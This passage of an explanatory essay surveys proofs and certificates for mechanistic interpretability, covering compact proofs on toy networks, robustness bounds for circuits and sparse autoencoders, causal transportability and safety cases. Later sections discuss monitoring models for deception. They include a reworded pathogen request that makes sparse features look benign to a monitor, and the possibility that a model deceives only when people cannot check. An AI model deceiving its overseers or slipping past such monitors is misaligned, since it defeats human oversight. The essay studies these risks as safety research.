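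Because the head takes a weighted average, the proof can replace a varied list with simpler ones. For example, if the network is right on the simpler lists made from [12, 31, 40, 20], such as [12, 12, 40, 20] and [31, 31, 40, 20], it must also be right on the original. Each simpler list keeps the largest number and the last number and contains at most one other value, which leaves at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of values. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every list, but it guarantees an accuracy of only 95.3%, because a list counts as wrong whenever the network fails on one of its simpler versions.

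Even shorter proofs guarantee less:

| Method of proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately, with a correction | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The correction helps when a proof considers two parts of a network separately. Suppose one part contributes 10 when an input *y* is 0 and nothing when *y* is 1, while another part does the reverse. Their total is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0, because the first minimum assumes *y* is 1 and the second assumes it is 0. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average effect of *y* from one part to the other before taking the minimums. They choose where to do this using their explanation of the network, which shows which parts barely depend on which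 inputs.

### Why a less faithful explanation gives a weaker guarantee

Mechanistic explanations nearly always omit parts of the network. When researchers test an explanation by ablation, they usually replace the omitted parts with zeros or averages. In a proof, they have to assume that those parts take whatever values would most reduce the network's performance, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

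For example, the head's attention scores form a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. According to the explanation, the scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number receiving attention, so a single pattern can approximate the whole table. The approximation is good because that pattern is on average about 620 times as strong as the next one. Proofs of the same type tended to guarantee a higher accuracy for networks where this ratio was higher, because the explanation was more faithful and left less worst-case error for the proof to allow for.

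Small errors can ruin a proof when they accumulate. Suppose a calculation contains 100 independent errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1. Their sum is typically about 1, positive or negative, but it could be as large as 10, and a proof has to allow for 10 unless someone can show that some of the errors cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. As one remedy, they suggest settling for heuristic arguments about typical cases, which ARC, the project's funder, is trying to develop.

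A faulty explanation can't make the guarantee false, however. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses a checking program that takes a network and an explanation and must return a number no higher than the network's true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. This makes a proof a much stricter test than labelling a feature, since the farmer could label a water feature "water bird" without noticing the mistake.

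### From toy problems to language models

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) later extended compact proofs to slightly more complicated networks, which add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. These networks contain a layer of 512 neurons that earlier explanations had treated as a black box. The layer estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one per neuron. Yip and colleagues used this to bound the error of the estimate without running the layer on every pair of numbers.

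Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. There are 120 reorderings, so the networks have 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof runs three times faster than trying every input and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Two earlier groups had given conflicting explanations of how such networks work, and neither was complete enough to yield a useful guarantee.

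In all these cases, people had to work out a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. The proof follows the crosscoder's error from layer to layer:

ε_l ≤ K_l ε_{l−1} + τ_l

where ε_l is the limit on the error at layer *l*, K_l is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and τ_l is the new error that arises there. If every layer can double a difference, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers, even if no new errors arise. In practice, the method gives useful bounds for some individual layers of a small story-writing model but none for the model as a whole. The paper concludes that the method isn't yet practical for large models.

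Researchers have got further with language models by proving something more modest, which is that an explanation stays close to the network when an input changes slightly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for circuits in small image models. They connect the circuit and the full network to the same input and use a verifier, a program that bounds a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs, to prove that

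‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every picture *z* within a small distance of a chosen one. Circuits that researchers had found by testing sample pictures could fail this test after tiny changes to the picture.

Such a certificate concerns faithfulness, so a circuit for ripples and reflections could earn one even though the bird detector misses the geese.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove similar limits for sparse autoencoders and transcoders in language models. In one of their examples, after a request about cultivating a pathogen was slightly reworded, the most active sparse features suggested workplace culture, so someone monitoring those features might have approved the request.

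Training a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 with the proof in mind reduced its proven error limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay active when the wording changed. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases after a minor rewording. A faithful explanation of an unstable model will also be unstable. Their verifier can't yet follow every rewording through the whole model, so they examine each layer separately, over the region spanned by the activations they observed there.

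These proofs may cover only very small changes to the input. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two attention heads in GPT-2 that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated words. They tried to prove that each head's main focus would stay the same if the numbers representing the words changed slightly. For changes of up to 0.0005, they could guarantee this on all 60 test sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other. At 0.002, they could not guarantee it for either head. They estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so a guarantee of this size doesn't cover replacing even one word. Their results for deeper layers are less secure than a strict proof because they rely on a sampled estimate multiplied by a safety factor.

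### What a proof about water birds would need

Gross and colleagues can prove that a network finds the largest number because "largest number" has an exact definition and the network has a finite set of possible inputs. To prove that a feature matches "water bird" or "honest", someone would need the same ingredients:

| What the proof needs | Largest number | Water bird | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
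| A formal definition | The number in the list that no other number exceeds | None in terms of pixels | None without a definition of what the model believes |
| A range of inputs | 16,777,216 lists | Every photograph the field camera might take | Every conversation the model might have |
| A proof that the feature fits the definition | Done for small networks, with help from an explanation | Impossible to state yet | Impossible to state yet |

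Interpretability helps with the last row because it can show how a feature depends on the input, which makes the proof shorter. It doesn't supply the definition or the range of inputs.

With both of these in place, distribution shift is much easier to deal with. If a proof shows that a network is right on the list 12, 31, 40, 20, the network is right on that list however often it appears. Someone with a new mix of lists only has to recalculate the average. Even without recalculating, they can limit how far accuracy falls. If no list becomes more than twice as common, the error rate can at most double, from 4.7% to 9.4%, so a proven accuracy of 95.3% can fall no lower than 90.6%.

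Photographs are also finite in number, but the number of possible colour pictures 224 pixels wide and 224 high has over 360,000 digits. Verifiers can sometimes handle sets this large by treating a whole region of pictures at once. The lack of a definition of "water bird" is a harder problem. A program that decided from the pixels whether a picture contains a water bird would be another bird detector, and the farmer would need a proof that it was right too.

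The farmer could avoid writing a general definition by relying on people's labels. Suppose someone confirms that a photograph shows a goose, and everyone agrees that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1% can't turn it into a picture of anything else. A verifier might then prove that the detector answers "water bird" for every picture within that range. This would certify that the detector matches the intended concept, but only for that photograph and its near copies. A photograph of the same goose taken a second later, with its head turned, would probably fall outside the range.

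Computer graphics could extend the proof to a wider range of inputs. A program that draws birds in landscapes could have a setting for the type of bird, which would define the concept. The farmer could then try to prove that the detector is right about every scene the program can draw, including geese on grass. Even a successful proof wouldn't guarantee that the detector is right about real photographs, because the farmer would still have to assume that the program's scenes cover everything important about the field.

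"Honest" is harder to define than "water bird". An honest model can still say something false if it's mistaken, so proving that its answers are true wouldn't prove that it's honest. A better definition might be that the model says "yes" only when it represents the statement as true, but then someone must identify which activations represent a statement as true. If researchers use a probe for this, the proof would show that the model's answers agree with the probe. They would still need to show that the probe tracks what the model believes, which is the same problem of matching internal features to concepts.

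### Guarantees that depend on something staying the same

A less demanding kind of guarantee is conditional. It says that a result from one setting will hold in another if certain parts of the mechanism haven't changed. Joshi and colleagues point to causal transportability, a theory by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, as the way to work out when conclusions about a network carry over. One of its basic results is

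P_new(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_old(y | do(x), z) · P_new(z)

The left side is the chance of outcome *y* in the new setting when someone sets *x* by hand. It equals the average of the effects measured for each value of a background condition *z* in the old setting, weighted by how common each value is in the new one. The formula holds if the effect for each value of *z* is the same in both settings.

For example, suppose the farmer switches on the detector's water feature for some training photographs. The detector's answer changes to "water bird" for 90% of those with an open horizon and 40% of those without. If 80% of the training photographs have an open horizon, the overall rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. If only 10% of the field photographs have one, the formula predicts a rate of 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%.

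The farmer can check the condition in this case. The detector has the same parameters in both places, and the farmer can switch on the feature in some field photographs and see whether the rates are still 90% and 40%, without labeling the birds. But the prediction is only about how the feature affects the detector's answer, not whether the answer is right.

A claim about birds instead requires that water birds on a given background activate the feature as often in the field as in training. The farmer could check that too, but only by labelling field photographs. If the training photographs included no water birds on land, there is no training rate for that combination, and the formula can't produce a prediction.

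For honesty, there may be no way to check whether a guarantee's assumptions hold on new inputs. Suppose that, in tests on questions people can answer, a feature is high in 95% of cases where a model says something it represents as false. If the feature is then used to monitor the model on questions nobody can answer, the 95% figure still applies only if lies about these questions affect the feature in the same way. Nobody can label the new answers to test this, and a model that deceives people only when they can't check might well handle these questions differently. The conditional guarantee is still useful because it makes the assumption explicit, but it provides no evidence that the assumption is true.

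### How much reliability researchers expect

Some people hope that interpretability will eventually allow very strong claims about safety. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), notes that developers can currently find jailbreaks only in practice. If they could look inside models, he writes, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". He also hopes they could describe what dangerous knowledge a model has.

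The word "all" includes inputs nobody has tried, so this claim has the same requirements as a proof about water birds. Developers would need to define a harmful response and show that no prompt can produce one. None of the proofs above comes close to this for a large model. Amodei does say "might", and he is describing a goal for future research, not what current methods can do.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view. He explains why he changed his mind in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), written in a personal capacity. People often argue that a deceptive AI system would find it much harder to fake its internal reasoning than to say the right things, but Nanda replies that interpretability has deep problems too, including superposition and errors in its best tools. He therefore doubts that current research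 will produce "high reliability methods" for judging the safety of superintelligent systems, whether through interpretability or anything else.

He tentatively takes "high reliability" to mean about a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Developers would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure to be 95% confident of that reliability. The tests would also have to resemble the real situation, which is difficult to arrange for a system that doesn't exist yet.

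Nanda also worries that although researchers can find evidence of deception inside a model, finding none doesn't rule it out, because they may have missed it. One reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another reader agreed in principle but thought that existing explanations account for only about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. A further reply warned that sparse autoencoder reconstructions might carry information nobody has noticed, so the supposedly understood part could contain the deception too.

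Nanda isn't very confident in his forecast. He thinks AI systems may one day do enormous amounts of interpretability research, and says he can't predict what that would achieve. He also wants the field to continue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls for a "portfolio of different things" that each add some confidence. This view fits his team's move from seeking a complete understanding of models to working on proxy tasks, which he describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

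### Evidence in a safety argument

Developers can justify using a system without proving that it is safe. They can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Interpretability can strengthen a safety case without providing a certificate.

Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. They have an interpretability test that flags 80% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If the model passes, the chance that it's deceptive falls to

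(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

This reduction is useful, but it depends on the test catching 80% of deceptive models. Developers would probably have to estimate that figure from models that researchers deliberately trained to deceive, which may be easier to catch than naturally deceptive ones. If the test catches only 20% of naturally deceptive models, a pass lowers the chance that a model is deceptive from 10% to 8.6%. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability, and a developer who reported 2.3% in this situation would be an example.

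Combining the test with others helps most when they fail in different cases. Suppose developers also use a behavioural test with the same error rates. If the two tests err independently, a model that passes both has only about a 0.5% chance of being deceptive. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 2.3%. Nanda argues that interpretability can provide signals that are less correlated with those from behavioural tests, which seems plausible because interpretability uses different information. But if researchers choose and label a "deception" feature using known examples of deceptive behaviour, both tests may miss unfamiliar kinds of deception.
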